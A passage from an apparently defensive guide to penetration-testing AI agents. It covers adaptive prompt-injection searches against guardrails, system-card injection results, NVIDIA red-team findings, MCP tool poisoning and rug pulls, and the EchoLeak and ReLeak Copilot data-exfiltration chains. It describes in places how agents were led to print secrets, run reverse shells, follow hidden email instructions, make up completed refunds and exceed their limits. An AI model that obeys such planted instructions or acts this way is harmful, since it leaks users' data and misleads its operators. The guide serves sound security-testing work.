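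The defences were of four types. Some add wording to the prompt, such as repeating the user's request after the untrusted text. Others train the model on known attacks, some put a separate filter in front of the model, and two rely on a secret test that an injected instruction should disrupt. Some of the defences aim to stop jailbreaks, in which a user gets a model to produce content its maker forbids, and the rest aim to stop injection.

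All the attacks followed the same loop, in which the attacker proposes text, scores the system's response, keeps the most promising candidates and uses them to produce new ones. Nasr and colleagues ran the loop in four ways: with gradients, which use the model's internal calculations to choose better words; with reinforcement learning, which trains an attacking model by rewarding success; with an evolutionary search, in which one model rewrites earlier attempts; and with human attackers.

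The table shows the search's results on AgentDojo, a public benchmark of everyday agent tasks such as handling email and booking travel. The agent ran on Gemini 2.5 Pro throughout. The attacker had up to 800 tries at each of 80 scenarios.

| Defence | Success of a fixed attack | Success of the adaptive search | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 74% |
| Spotlighting (marks off text by its source) | 28% | 99% | 75% |
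| Sandwiching (repeats the user's request) | 21% | 95% | 73% |
| Protect AI (filter) | 15% | 90% | 39% |
| PIGuard (filter) | 0% | 71% | 39% |
| PromptGuard (filter) | 26% | 94% | 72% |
| Model Armor (filter) | 28% | 90% | 59% |
| MELON (secret second run) | 0% | 89% | 58% |

PIGuard and MELON blocked the fixed attack every time. PIGuard also did best against the search, but an agent using it completed about half as many ordinary tasks as an undefended one. Half of the successful attacks on the undefended agent took 13 tries or fewer, and PIGuard raised that median only to 46.

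The results for GPT-5 Mini show why the guardrail needs its own test. With no defence, the fixed attack never succeeded and the search succeeded in 75% of scenarios. Adding PromptGuard changed neither figure. Someone who tested only the protected system with fixed attacks might have credited PromptGuard with blocking every attack.

On another model, Llama 3.3 70B, the search beat the MELON defence in 76% of scenarios when the attacker knew nothing about how it worked, and in 95% when the attacker knew its design. This supports giving testers full knowledge of the guardrails, since the owner can't assume the design will stay secret.

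More than 500 people also attacked the defences in a competition with $20,000 in prizes. At least one person succeeded in each of the 29 scenarios that both people and the search attempted, while the search succeeded in 69% of them. The comparison favours the people, because many of them worked on each scenario and the search had a single run. Among the people who tried all 29, the best broke 75%. A tester with limited time can use software to find the easy failures and give people the cases it can't break, which is roughly how DeepKeep divided its work.

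Automated attackers also learn to get high scores without succeeding. One repeated a phrase many times, which raised the measured likelihood of the target response but achieved nothing useful. Nasr and colleagues checked every attack by hand.

These success rates are close to a worst case. Nasr and colleagues assumed an attacker with large resources because they wanted to know whether a defence could be broken, not how many resources that would take. Their search against the filters also used each filter's confidence score, which someone using a shop's chat window would not normally see. They still consider filters useful for stopping unsophisticated attacks. They left out defences that fix the sequence of tool calls before the agent reads any untrusted text, because their attacks were certain to fail against these in most of the chosen scenarios. Such designs restrict what the agent can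 do, but they don't depend on the model or a filter detecting an attack.

### More successful attacks, weaker agent

After a test, a developer may retrain the model on the attacks that worked. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a November study from the University of Waterloo, Zhejiang University and KTH Royal Institute of Technology, found a case where retraining on a larger collection of attacks produced a weaker agent.

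The researchers ran two published attack tools, RL-Hammer and PISmith, against Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on 560 practice tasks. PISmith succeeded on 68.75% of the tasks and collected 7,132 successful injections, while RL-Hammer succeeded on 33.39% and collected 4,282. The researchers then retrained one copy of the model on each tool's injections and tested both copies on 40 AgentDojo tasks, using three attacks that neither copy had seen. They repeated the experiment with another model, Llama 3.1 8B, and with another retraining method, in which the model imitates recorded good behaviour instead of learning from rewards.

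| Model and retraining method | Hijacked at worst, RL-Hammer's attacks | Hijacked at worst, PISmith's attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, rewards | 27.5% (11 tasks) | 47.5% (19 tasks) |
| Qwen3-4B, imitation | 15.0% (6) | 12.5% (5) |
| Llama 3.1 8B, rewards | 25.0% (10) | 27.5% (11) |
| Llama 3.1 8B, imitation | 15.0% (6) | 20.0% (8) |

"At worst" means the highest rate among the three unseen attacks. PISmith's larger collection produced the weaker agent in three of the four comparisons. Only one of the gaps is large, and the others are differences of one or two tasks. The researchers chose the 40 tasks because simple attacks had already succeeded on them against the unprotected Qwen3-4B, so the percentages apply to known weak spots, not ordinary use.

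Their explanation is that an attack tool that finds a working trick keeps rewording it. Both tools have features meant to encourage variety, but these assess the text rather than the method. According to its paper, RL-Hammer met the variety requirement by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) likewise notes that attackers trained this way tend to produce little variety. To test the idea, He and colleagues had a language model break successful attacks down into strategies and score how well each collection accounted for unseen ones. Both tools' scores stopped improving early. Nobody has checked this scoring against human judgement, and the researchers don't claim that a lack of variety is the whole cause.

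Their own tool, PIPETTE, earns an extra reward when a successful attack uses a new strategy. On Qwen3-4B, it broke 70.54% of the practice tasks, slightly more than PISmith. Retraining with rewards on the attacks PIPETTE collected cut the worst attack success rate to 20%. Many successful attacks are therefore not a problem, as long as they cover different weaknesses.

This is a reason for penetration testers to group successful attacks by method. If 300 messages get past the refund assistant by imitating an instruction from the shop, the report should list one weakness with 300 examples. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* suggests asking vendors how many distinct techniques they tried, how well the agent resisted an attacker with hundreds of attempts, and how often the hardened agent still finished its job.

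He and colleagues tested the PromptGuard filter under one fixed attack on Qwen3-4B. With the filter, the agent carried out the attacker's task in 0.24% of cases, compared with 46.19% without it. But it also completed the user's task less often, in 16.19% of cases compared with 31.90%. PromptGuard discards the whole document when it flags an injection, including the information the user needs. The agent retrained with PIPETTE carried out the attacker's task in 1.43% of cases and completed the user's task in 58.10%.

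The filter's false-alarm rate would not reveal this loss. On clean tasks, the agent protected by PromptGuard completed 63.92%, slightly more than the unprotected agent's 61.86%. The loss appears only under attack, so a tester also has to measure how many user tasks the agent completes during attacks. An attacker who can't take control of the refund assistant may still be able to stop it serving customers by putting obvious injections in the records it reads.

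The owner needs such measurements for their own configuration, because results from another system may not apply. In He and colleagues' test, the PIGuard filter did not reduce the number of clean AgentDojo tasks that Qwen3-4B completed, but in Nasr and colleagues' test it nearly halved the number that Gemini 2.5 Pro completed. The tests used different models and may also have used different filter settings.

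The strength of the attacker matters just as much. Nasr and colleagues broke Meta SecAlign, a model trained to resist injection, in 96% of scenarios, using Gemini 2.5 Pro to write the attacks. He and colleagues used a similar kind of search with a 4-billion-parameter attacker against a smaller version, and succeeded on 12.5% of tasks. The smaller version was also less capable, and attacks succeeded on only 17.5% of tasks even against its unprotected counterpart, so the attacker doesn't explain the whole gap. PIPETTE's worst result under this search, a 10% attack success rate, also comes from the weak attacker, and He and colleagues say attacks with a larger budget may succeed more often.

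### Injection results in system cards

Model developers publish injection test results in system cards, the safety reports that accompany a release. These give an owner some idea of how resistant a model is before any guardrails or tools are added. Attackers' success rates can rise sharply with the number of attempts. VentureBeat cites the February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, for which Anthropic tested a version that operates software through its graphical interface. Without extra safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt, the success rate was 78.6% without the safeguards and 57.1% with them. In a restricted coding environment, none of the 200 attempts against the same model succeeded.

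Later models did better, though the settings and attempt counts differ.

| Model | Setting | Attempts allowed | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Graphical interface, with safeguards | 200 | 57.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Restricted coding environment | 200 | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Coding, adaptive attacks | 200 per scenario | 2.09% |
| Claude Fable 5 (June 2026) | Coding, adaptive attacks | 200 per scenario | 0.41% |
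| Claude Opus 4.8 | Gray Swan's general injection test | 15 | 5.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) | Gray Swan's general injection test | 15 | 2.0% |

The coding figures for Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 come from Digital Applied (2026), a company blog that cites the system card. The Decoder reports the results on the test by Gray Swan, an AI security company. It also reports that no attack on Opus 5 as a browser agent succeeded in 129 scenarios. Developers change their attacks between system cards, so the coding results don't show that Fable 5 is weaker than Opus 4.6. OpenAI said in July that its latest models had saturated the commonly used robustness tests. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes the automated attacker that the company trained in response.

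According to *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026), OpenAI reported on 7 October that GPT-6 Sol was 99.99% robust to direct injection but 97.13% robust to indirect injection. The indirect failure rate of 2.87% looks close to Opus 5's 2.0% on Gray Swan's test, but the two can be compared only if the attacks and the number of attempts match.

Gray Swan's independent tracker, launched in late 2026, gives all models the same limit of 15 attacks. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that attackers compromised Google's Gemini 4 Argon 2.3% of the time and Nvidia's open Nemotron 3.5 Super VL 94.3%. Because models differ this much, an owner who replaces an agent's model should repeat the whole stage, even if the prompts and guardrails stay the same.

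A low attack success rate in a system card is also weak evidence that an agent will follow a particular product's rules. Most of these tests measure whether a stranger's hidden instruction takes control of the agent, but the Cornwall assistant promised a free night to the customer it was talking to. A tester who wants to compare an agent with its model's system card should allow at least as many attempts as the developer did, and report the success rate after both the first and last attempts.

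## Testing tools and code execution: what NVIDIA's red team found in working agents

The second stage tests what an attacker could do with the agent's tools once their text has got past the model. NVIDIA's *Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents*, published on 30 July 2026, draws on six months of assessments by the company's red team. The agents ranged from simple coding tools to assistants that run all the time, and people used most of them through chat. Those the team exploited typically shared four failures: no control over who could use them, tools that could run any code, no limits on outgoing network traffic, and secrets stored in plain text.

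### Four recurring failures

Weak access control was the most common problem. Several agents held an individual user's credentials but answered anyone with access to the internal network, so one person could act with another's rights. The team could often extract the credentials too, and then use them without the agent. To check for this, a tester writes to the agent from an account that should have no access, then from one with fewer rights than the agent, and looks in the trace for tool calls. NVIDIA recommends that an agent respond only to named, authenticated users and have no more rights than the person asking. It reports that agents which ignored unauthorised users were much harder to test. A shop whose refund assistant has to answer strangers can follow only the second part of this advice, by limiting each conversation to the customer's rights.

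Many agents can run arbitrary code because their developers gave them a command line, which handles many routine jobs without a separate tool for each. Owners try to make this safe by having a second model review each command, by allowing only listed commands, or by trusting the agent's own model. NVIDIA considers all three limited protection, because a command that runs a project's tests or installs a package looks routine to a reviewing model but also runs whatever code the tests or package contain. An agent without a command line may have the same problem if it can write to a settings file that another program later executes.

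The tester asks the agent to do a routine task that would also create a harmless marker file, then checks whether the file appears. The tester also tries to write a marker to each location that other programs load code from. NVIDIA advises leaving out command-line tools where possible. If an agent needs one, NVIDIA recommends a short list of permitted commands, packages only from approved sources, and a sandbox that limits what code can reach.

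A break-in is much more useful to an attacker when outgoing traffic is unrestricted, because they can send data out or make the agent's machine open a reverse shell, a connection back to the attacker that works as a remote command line. The tester repeats the setup check on unlisted addresses from the place where the agent's code runs, since its network rules may differ from those in the rest of the system. NVIDIA recommends blocking all outgoing connections except those the task needs, with controls that the agent can't alter. When owners had done this, the testers had to work entirely through the agent, which slowed them down because they had to keep it cooperative, get around its output filters and restart the session when it began to refuse.

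The plain-text secrets often came from environment variables, which are values the operating system holds in memory for a program. Developers often pass keys to programs this way, which is reasonable when only their own code runs there, but an agent that can run commands can print the keys. The team also found tokens in code repositories, configuration files and command histories. A tester can put a different canary credential in each of these places and search replies and outgoing traffic for them. NVIDIA recommends a separate secrets manager and short-lived tokens with narrow rights, which the owner revokes when the task ends.

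Network limits alone didn't protect the secrets. In some tests, the team gave the agent tasks that looked legitimate but would produce errors, then led it to "discover" that the secrets were the cause. The agent printed them in the chat, which no network rule blocked.

NVIDIA doesn't say how many agents the team assessed, how many it failed to exploit, which models they ran on or how many attempts the attacks took, so readers can't work out how often even the most common failure occurs. It also doesn't report retesting any agent after its owner made the recommended changes, so the claim that these controls are highly effective is the team's judgement. NVIDIA also has a product to promote, since it recommends its own sandbox, OpenShell, alongside Docker and virtual machines. The four failures are still worth testing for because each has a clear mechanism that a tester can confirm on any agent.

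### Testing the tools in order

For each tool in the inventory, the tester writes down what its credentials allow, how much of that access the job needs, and the worst an attacker could do with it. For the refund assistant, the list might look like this.

| Tool | What its credentials allow | What the job needs | Worst effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order lookup | Reading every order in the shop | Reading the current customer's orders | A stranger collects every customer's name and address |
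| Refund | Any payment the payment company accepts | Up to £100 back to the card that paid | An attacker empties the shop's account |
| Email | Sending anything to anyone from the shop's address | Confirmations to the current customer | An attacker defrauds customers in the shop's name |
| Code environment | Running any script, with internet access | Simple sums | An attacker takes over the machine and any keys on it |

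The tester starts with the tools that have far more rights than they need.

**Calling tools without the model.** The tester calls each tool directly, with values that a well-behaved model would never send. Parameters may be missing, negative, far too long or of the wrong type. A file path may lead out of the permitted folder, and a search term may change the meaning of a database query. A web address may point to a machine inside the company's network, so the tool makes a request the attacker couldn't make directly (server-side request forgery). Dehghantanha and Homayoun list ambiguous types and unsafe joining of text into commands among the weaknesses of tools.

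Padilla (2026), in *Exposed by Design*, tested 414 live servers that offer tools to agents over the internet and reported 68 vulnerabilities, including all of these except the badly formed parameters. Some of the evidence is indirect. Padilla infers one request forgery from a response that took 11.9 seconds instead of the usual 0.3, which suggests that the server tried to reach an internal address but doesn't show that it got anything back. A tester with their own copy of a system can get better evidence by adding a mock internal service and checking its log for the request. Only 19 of Padilla's advisories are public so far, so other researchers can't yet check most of the findings. *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (2026) collects 53 vulnerabilities from 45 tool servers, which testers can use as further cases.

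**Calling tools through the model.** The tester then tries to produce the same calls by talking to the agent or planting text that it reads. The model may correct a bad value, refuse to pass it on, or add something the tester didn't ask for. If the harmful call gets through, an attacker with only a chat window can exploit the flaw. Otherwise, the tool still needs repair, though perhaps less urgently.

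An agent often has rights that its user lacks. For example, a junior employee can't open the salary file, but the company's agent can. The employee asks the agent for a summary and gets one, because the file store checks only the agent's account. The employee didn't need to trick the model, which had no information showing that the request was improper. To find such cases, the tester tries a forbidden action from the user's own account, confirms that the system refuses, and then asks the agent to do it. The fix is to pass the user's identity to the tool and check the user's rights there.

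Tool calls that are harmless on their own can do harm in sequence. The refund assistant is allowed to look up orders and send emails, but an attacker who combines the two can get it to email them a stranger's address. The tester looks for pairs in which one tool reads something private and another sends or changes something. Four tools make only 12 ordered pairs, or 16 if the same tool can run twice, so the tester can try them all. Thirty tools make 870 pairs even without repeats, so the tester has to start with those that have the worst effects. Some pairs bypass a restriction. *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk*, which NVIDIA's red team published in January 2026, says that attackers often reach a restricted tool through an approved one.

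NVIDIA considers three sandbox limits mandatory for agents that run code: no connections to arbitrary sites, no writing outside the workspace, and no writing to configuration files, even those inside the workspace. The tester attempts each forbidden action from a second script that the agent's script has started. The second script matters because the application can inspect a tool call before it runs but can't monitor what a program does once it has started other programs. Limits set by the operating system apply to all of these programs.

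Network tests should include name lookups, the requests that turn a web address into a numerical one, because an attacker can hide data in them. To test time limits, the tester runs a script that never finishes and another that leaves a process in the background, to check that the sandbox stops both. The tester also leaves a marker file in one session and looks for it in the next, because a reused sandbox can accumulate code and credentials from earlier tasks.

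Many products put only the command line in the sandbox. Startup scripts, file editors and hooks (commands that run automatically on certain events) may run outside it, so the tester repeats the file and network tests from each one. Many sandboxes also share the host machine's kernel, the core of its operating system, so a kernel flaw could let code escape. NVIDIA recommends a virtual machine with its own kernel. If the design documents show a shared kernel, the tester can report it without trying to break it.

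When an agent asks a person to approve an action, the screen should show the exact values that the tool will receive. If it shows the model's summary instead, an attacker who controls the model also controls what the person reads. The tester makes the summary differ from the actual values and checks which one appears. They then change a value after approval, and repeat the action to check whether one approval covers later calls. NVIDIA says that systems should never store approvals, because a stored approval for a legitimate change to a startup file could also let an attacker change that file later.

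People also stop reading approval requests when they get too many. NVIDIA's *How to Govern Autonomous Agents in Enterprise AI Factories* describes a design in which a person must approve every action that changes something. For a busy agent, that could produce the habit of automatic approval that the January guidance warns about. With the owner's agreement, the tester can put a few plainly wrong requests among a normal day's approvals and count how many the staff accept. The January guidance calls for blocking the most dangerous actions whether or not a user approves them.

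### Why the model's words prove nothing

PyRIT (Python Risk Identification Toolkit) is Microsoft's free tool for automatically attacking language models. It sends prompts, adapts them over several turns, scores the replies and keeps a record. Cloud Security Alliance's *Evaluating PyRIT for Agentic AI Red Teaming* (2026) finds that it does this well but doesn't run or control agents. PyRIT only partially supports testing for tool misuse, because it can score what a model writes about using a tool but can't observe the tool call. In the report's example, an agent sends a request to a financial system, and PyRIT captures the agent's reply but not the consequences of the request.

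Some of the report's test recipes are misleading on this point. One asks the tester to raise an agent's permissions in PyRIT and then try to reach restricted databases, although the report says elsewhere that PyRIT simulates roles and permissions. A reply in which the model accepts an administrator role does not give it administrator rights. A companion article, the Cloud Security Alliance's *Agentic AI Red Teaming* (2026), includes an "exploit success rate" among its suggested measures, but without a record of tool calls, testers can only count replies that look compliant.

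Suppose a tester asks the refund assistant for £5,000. The reply, the trace and the test payment account can disagree in several ways.

| Model's reply | Trace | Payment account | What the tester concludes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says it has paid | No refund call | No payment | The model made up the refund |
| Says it has paid | Refund call, which the tool rejected | No payment | The model broke its rules, but the tool's limit worked |
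| Refuses | Refund call | £5,000 paid | The tool has no working limit, and a score based on replies would count this as a pass |
| Says it has paid | Refund call, marked successful | No payment | The tool reports success wrongly |

The third row can happen when an output filter replaces the model's answer after the tool has already run. The last row shows why the tester needs the payment account as well as the trace. A trace may record that the agent started a script without showing what the script did, so the tester has to prove a sandbox failure from the changed file or the log of the machine the script contacted.

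The Cloud Security Alliance suggests using PyRIT to generate attacks at scale, connecting the agent to a system that records real tool calls, and comparing the model's output with the agent's actions. This is a sensible use of PyRIT because the owner gets many attempts cheaply, and the tester can ignore the automatic score when it conflicts with the records.

### Tool servers that other people run

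Many agents get tools from outside developers through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that Anthropic introduced in November 2024. An MCP server sends the agent a name, a description and a list of accepted values for each tool. The agent's software puts the description into the model's context, so whoever writes it can give the model instructions before the user has asked for anything. In tool poisoning, an attacker hides instructions in the description. In a rug pull, an attacker runs a harmless server until people trust it, then makes it malicious.

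Kraishan (2026), in *Same Name, Different Server*, measured how common such problems are in the public MCP registry, which listed 21,643 servers in August 2026. Kraishan scanned the source code of 14,353 of them for known patterns of weakness. The scan flagged a serious weakness in 11.1%, or about 7.6% after correcting for false alarms, mostly because servers accepted connections too freely.

The scan found no tool poisoning. *Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection* (2026) reports that an earlier study of 1,899 open-source servers found it in 5.5%. Kraishan thinks that differences in detectors may explain such gaps as much as differences between the servers. The scan could also have missed poisoning, because it checked only the tool definitions it could recover, which came from 4,238 of the 13,051 repositories it fetched, and it would miss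 disguised instructions. The result is good evidence that crude poisoning is rare in this registry, but testers still have to read the descriptions of the tools their own agent uses.

Changes after approval look like a bigger problem. Of the 8,900 servers with more than one version, 40.6% had changed a description or destination while keeping the same identifiers, and 4.2% had moved their remote address to a different host. Kraishan believes most of the moves were routine, but an agent's owner gets no notice of them and can't tell a routine move from a takeover. The 40.6% covers only changes to servers' registry entries. The registry doesn't keep versions of the tool definitions, so it can't be used to measure how often the tools changed. Among servers that changed, the median first change came on the day of publication.

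A test of a third-party server can therefore go out of date within hours. The tester saves the server's address and the full definition of every tool, then alters each one in the test copy to see whether the agent's software notices. Kraishan recommends that the software record the address and package at first use and alert the user to any later change. The tester also checks whether a server forwards the caller's credentials to other services, which would let the server act there with the caller's authority. Kraishan's corrected estimate is that about 0.5% of the scanned servers do this.

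Findings from automatic scanners need checking as well. Kraishan examined 294 of the scanner's findings by hand and judged 56% real. For command injection, in which a server passes untrusted text to a command line, the figure was only 17%. If testers copied such output into a penetration test report without checking it, developers would spend time looking for many flaws that don't exist.

### Running code by accident and by design

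Concern about model-written code predates today's agents. *Demystifying RCE Vulnerabilities in LLM-Integrated Apps* (Liu, Deng and colleagues, 2023, presented at a security conference in 2024) examined 11 frameworks that developers use to build applications on language models. It found 20 flaws, 19 of which allowed remote code execution, meaning that an outsider could run code on the application's server. Usually, the framework asked the model to write code, for instance to answer a question about a spreadsheet, and then ran that code without an adequate check.

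Liu and colleagues then attacked 51 applications and broke into 17. They ran code on 16 and tampered with a database query on the other. They got a full remote command line on 14 and could become the machine's administrator on four. The PandasAI framework had its own sandbox that restricted certain words and functions, but the researchers escaped it by using features of Python. Auto-GPT blocked their attack by running each piece of code in a separate Docker container, though other researchers had earlier escaped that container by overwriting its configuration file. NVIDIA's advice that a sandbox must not be able to edit its own configuration addresses the same weakness.

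More flaws have come to light since then, and *Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities* (2026) collects 116 vulnerabilities in systems built around language models. But coding agents now run model-written code on purpose. They write a program, run its tests, read the errors and try again, often with all the permissions of the developer whose computer they use. Getting such an agent to run code therefore counts as a finding only if the tester can show that the code reached something outside its proper workspace, such as the developer's keys or another project.

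NVIDIA considers indirect injection the main threat to coding agents. An attacker can put instructions in a code repository, a proposed change, a project's history or an MCP server's response. Files that hold standing instructions for the agent are especially useful to an attacker because they can affect later tasks. A poisoned configuration file in a shared repository can affect everyone who copies the repository. NVIDIA therefore wants only people to be able to edit these files, and the agent should not be able to edit them even with a person's approval.

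### Is a model that refuses protection enough?

Some owners rely on the model to refuse harmful requests, which is more reasonable now than it was in 2023. The system cards discussed earlier show that the strongest models resist many injection attacks. NVIDIA agrees that frontier models are harder to manipulate and recommends using them, although it lists this control last. It also says that someone with enough time and skill can still manipulate nearly all of them, but gives no figures for either.

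The team's methods are better evidence. Testers often told an agent that they were debugging it or were administrators, and one agent then wrote and ran a reverse shell for them. They extracted secrets by asking for a little more in each message. They also asked for ordinary tasks with harmful side effects, such as installing a package they had prepared. Developers could train a model to treat administrator claims as suspicious, but it is much harder to do the same for package installation in a coding agent, which needs to install packages to do its job.

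Liu and colleagues had to overcome the model's resistance or the framework's surrounding instructions in seven of the 16 applications where they ran code. Of the 34 applications they failed to break, 13 didn't work properly and ten couldn't run code. Two were safe because they ran code in the user's browser instead of on the server. The model's refusal was not among the causes the researchers identified, though they couldn't explain six of the failures. The models of that time were much weaker, so these results are weak evidence of how often a current model would refuse.

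Even a model that recognised every attack wouldn't solve the problem of borrowed authority, where the request may be honest. It also couldn't protect a tool that an attacker calls directly. And an agent can exceed its limits without an attacker, as happened in the summer's test incidents.

Controls outside the model have gaps, and sandboxes can have flaws. A refund tool that perfectly enforces a £100 limit will still pay £80 to a customer who lies about a broken lamp, unless the assistant or a member of staff stops it. The owner therefore needs both outside controls and good judgement from the model, but anything that a tool must never do should be impossible whatever the model decides. A tester can check this by trying the most harmful calls with the real model, then with a simple program that requests them every time. If the real model refuses a call but the program succeeds, the owner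 is relying on the model alone to prevent it.

### Three checks on the refund tool

The shop wrote its £100 refund limit in the system prompt, so the refund tool itself may not enforce one. The tester calls the tool directly for £100, £100.01 and £5,000, then tries a negative amount and a different currency. Only the £100 refund should go through automatically. Next, the tester requests two £60 refunds on a single £80 order, and sends one valid request twice, as an agent might after a slow reply. It is unclear from the shop's rule whether the £100 limit applies per payment, per order or per day, so the owner has to decide before anyone can call the result a pass. The tester confirms which refunds went through by checking the list of payments in the mock payment service.

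To test whether the refund tool checks the customer's identity, the tester creates two customers and places an order for each. Logged in as the first, they ask the assistant to refund the second customer's order to the first customer's card. They then call the tool directly with the second customer's number in the request. The tool should take the customer's identity from the login and ignore any customer number the model supplies. It should also send the refund only to the card used for the order. If the money goes to the first customer, the tester has used the shop's authority to get a refund owed to someone else, even if the assistant treated the first customer as the right recipient.

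A £180 refund needs a staff member's approval. The tester plants a note in the order that leads the assistant to describe it as a routine £18 refund, then checks the approval screen, which should take the amount, order and card directly from the tool call. After the staff member approves, the tester changes the card and sends the request again, which should require a new approval. As evidence, the tester keeps a copy of the screen with the matching entry in the payment account. If the screen shows £18 and the account shows £180, the staff member did not approve the payment the shop made.

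## Testing stored data and retrieval: the EchoLeak flaw and poisoned documents

The third stage tests the agent's knowledge base, the index over it, and its memory. The tester checks whether an outsider can add text to the store that changes a later answer, and whether the wrong person can retrieve private records from it. In 2025, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Microsoft's office software, combined the two problems. One email from a stranger could make the assistant leak a company's data.

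### How EchoLeak got past each boundary

Researchers at Aim Security, a company that protects AI systems, found the flaw in January 2025 and named it EchoLeak. It is listed in the public catalogue of software flaws as CVE-2025-32711. Copilot answers an employee's question by searching that employee's mailbox, files and chats, and the company's internal sites. Only employees can query Copilot, but anyone can put text in a mailbox it searches by sending an email.

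*Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) gives the research team's account of the attack. The attacker sent an employee an email containing instructions. When the employee later asked Copilot about a work topic, its search retrieved the email along with internal documents. The model followed the instructions, chose the most sensitive information in its context and put it into the web address of an image. The employee's browser tried to load the image without the employee clicking anything, and the request carried the data to the attacker's server.

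Several protections stood along this route, and each had its own gap.

| Boundary | What should have protected it | Why it failed |
|---|---|---|
| From outside email to the model's context | Separation of outside and internal sources | By default, Copilot searched both together |
| From data to instruction | A classifier that looks for injected instructions | The email read like a request to its human recipient and never mentioned AI |
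| From the outsider's text to private data | Limits on what untrusted text can make the model use | Everything in the context was equally available |
| From the answer to the screen | A filter that removes outside links | The filter missed a less common way of writing them |
| From the screen to the internet | A list of sites from which the browser may load images | A Microsoft service on the list would fetch other addresses on request |
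| From the answer back to its source | References to the documents used | The email told its reader not to mention it, and Copilot complied |

Ravia considers the third failure the core of the attack and calls it an "LLM scope violation". An email from outside the company should not be able to direct the use of information from inside it.

The attack also depended on Copilot finding the email, and it would rarely find a short one on a single topic. The researchers therefore wrote a long email with sections on many office subjects. They assumed that Copilot would split it into passages and compare each one with the employee's question, so that more questions would closely match a passage. They couldn't inspect Copilot's search system to confirm this, but their demonstration worked for questions on various topics. Ravia doesn't report how often it worked.

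Microsoft made its first repairs in April 2025 and completed the fix on its own servers in May, according to *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025), which compiled its timeline from public reports. Customers had nothing to install. SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration* reports Microsoft's statement that nobody had exploited the flaw in the wild. Microsoft scored the flaw's severity at 9.3 out of 10, but the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5, as *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) notes.

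The discoverers' accounts disagree about whether customers could have protected themselves. Ravia writes that, to the team's knowledge, no administrator setting would have prevented the attack. Aim Security's *EchoLeak* page mentions a setting that makes Copilot ignore external emails. An owner who relies on such a setting should have testers send an email from outside and check whether its text ever appears in Copilot's answers.

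### More ways out in 2026

*How Microsoft defends against indirect prompt injection attacks* (Microsoft, July 2025) explains the company's general approach but doesn't name EchoLeak. Microsoft distinguishes probabilistic defences, such as a classifier that catches many injections but may miss some, from deterministic ones, which guarantee that a particular attack will fail. Because Microsoft expects some injections to succeed, it restricts the data Copilot can use and blocks known ways of sending data out, including certain untrusted links.

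This approach works only for the exits that Microsoft has identified. On 3 December 2026, the same research team, by then part of Cato Networks, published three new attacks on Copilot under the name ReLeak. Infosecurity Magazine's *Three Zero-Click Vulnerabilities Discovered in Microsoft 365 Copilot* explains that all three started with an email and got past Microsoft's injection protections. In one, Copilot put confidential data in an image address that Microsoft's search engine, Bing, then fetched. In another, Copilot created an office document containing a web address, which Microsoft's background software visited. The third sent data directly from the environment where Copilot runs code, which was supposed to have no outside connection.

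Microsoft fixed the code environment on 17 September and the other two routes on 11 and 15 November. Cato knew of no affected customers. Cato sells protection against such attacks, so its complaint that Microsoft has made too little progress is partly advertising. Still, Microsoft accepted that the flaws were real.

Another 2026 flaw, SearchLeak, also let attackers use Bing to get data out. SC Media's *SearchLeak vulnerability allows data theft from Microsoft 365 Copilot Enterprise* describes an attack in which the victim clicks a link that contains the instructions, so the attacker doesn't need to plant anything in a mailbox. Microsoft's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026), published on 4 June, rates the flaw critical, gives it a score of 6.5 and records no exploitation.

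A tester looking for similar flaws lists every component that might contact a web address for the agent, including link previews, document converters and the code environment. They put a canary in a private document, plant an instruction in an outside email and ask the agent an ordinary question. Then they check whether the canary reaches a mock server they control. Watching the user's computer isn't enough because the request can come from the service's own machines, as it did in ShadowLeak, a similar flaw in ChatGPT's Deep Research tool that OpenAI fixed in August 2025. *Compositional Threat Analysis* points out that the victim's browser and the company's monitoring software might therefore have no record of the request.

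### Who can write to each source?

The inventory lists who should be able to write to each data source. The tester checks this by trying to add a harmless, unusual phrase to each source, using the least trusted account that might work. For the refund assistant, they open a ticket as a customer, send an email from an unknown address and attach a document. They then search the index for each phrase, and search again after the next scheduled update, because some stores take in new documents only once a day.

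Testers also compare what a person sees with what the index contains. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Defender for Office 365 Blocks Prompt Injections* (2026) explains that attackers can hide text in an email's body or attachment, and that Microsoft's search system indexes that text and makes it available to Copilot. Someone who approves documents by reading them would miss the hidden text.

If a stranger's phrase enters the index, the tester has found a way in and next needs to find out what someone could do with it. This isn't yet a serious finding, since a shop may have good reasons to let its assistant search old tickets.

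### Does retrieval respect each user's permissions?

Search software can return a document the user is not allowed to open, for instance if the index stores passages from many files without recording who may read each one. Dehghantanha and Homayoun compare this to a familiar web flaw in which a site shows a record to anyone who requests it by number.

To test for it, the tester makes a table of users and documents, puts a different canary in each document, and agrees with the owner on which documents each user should be able to retrieve. A small table for the shop could look like this.

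| Document | Customer A | Customer B | Support staff | Finance staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer A's ticket | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Customer B's ticket | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Returns policy | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Suppliers' price list | No | No | No | Yes |

The tester tries all 16 combinations, first by querying the index with each user's credentials and then by asking the assistant. The canary should appear in nine of them but not in the other seven. Checking only those seven would not be enough, because a useless index that returned nothing to anyone would pass them all.

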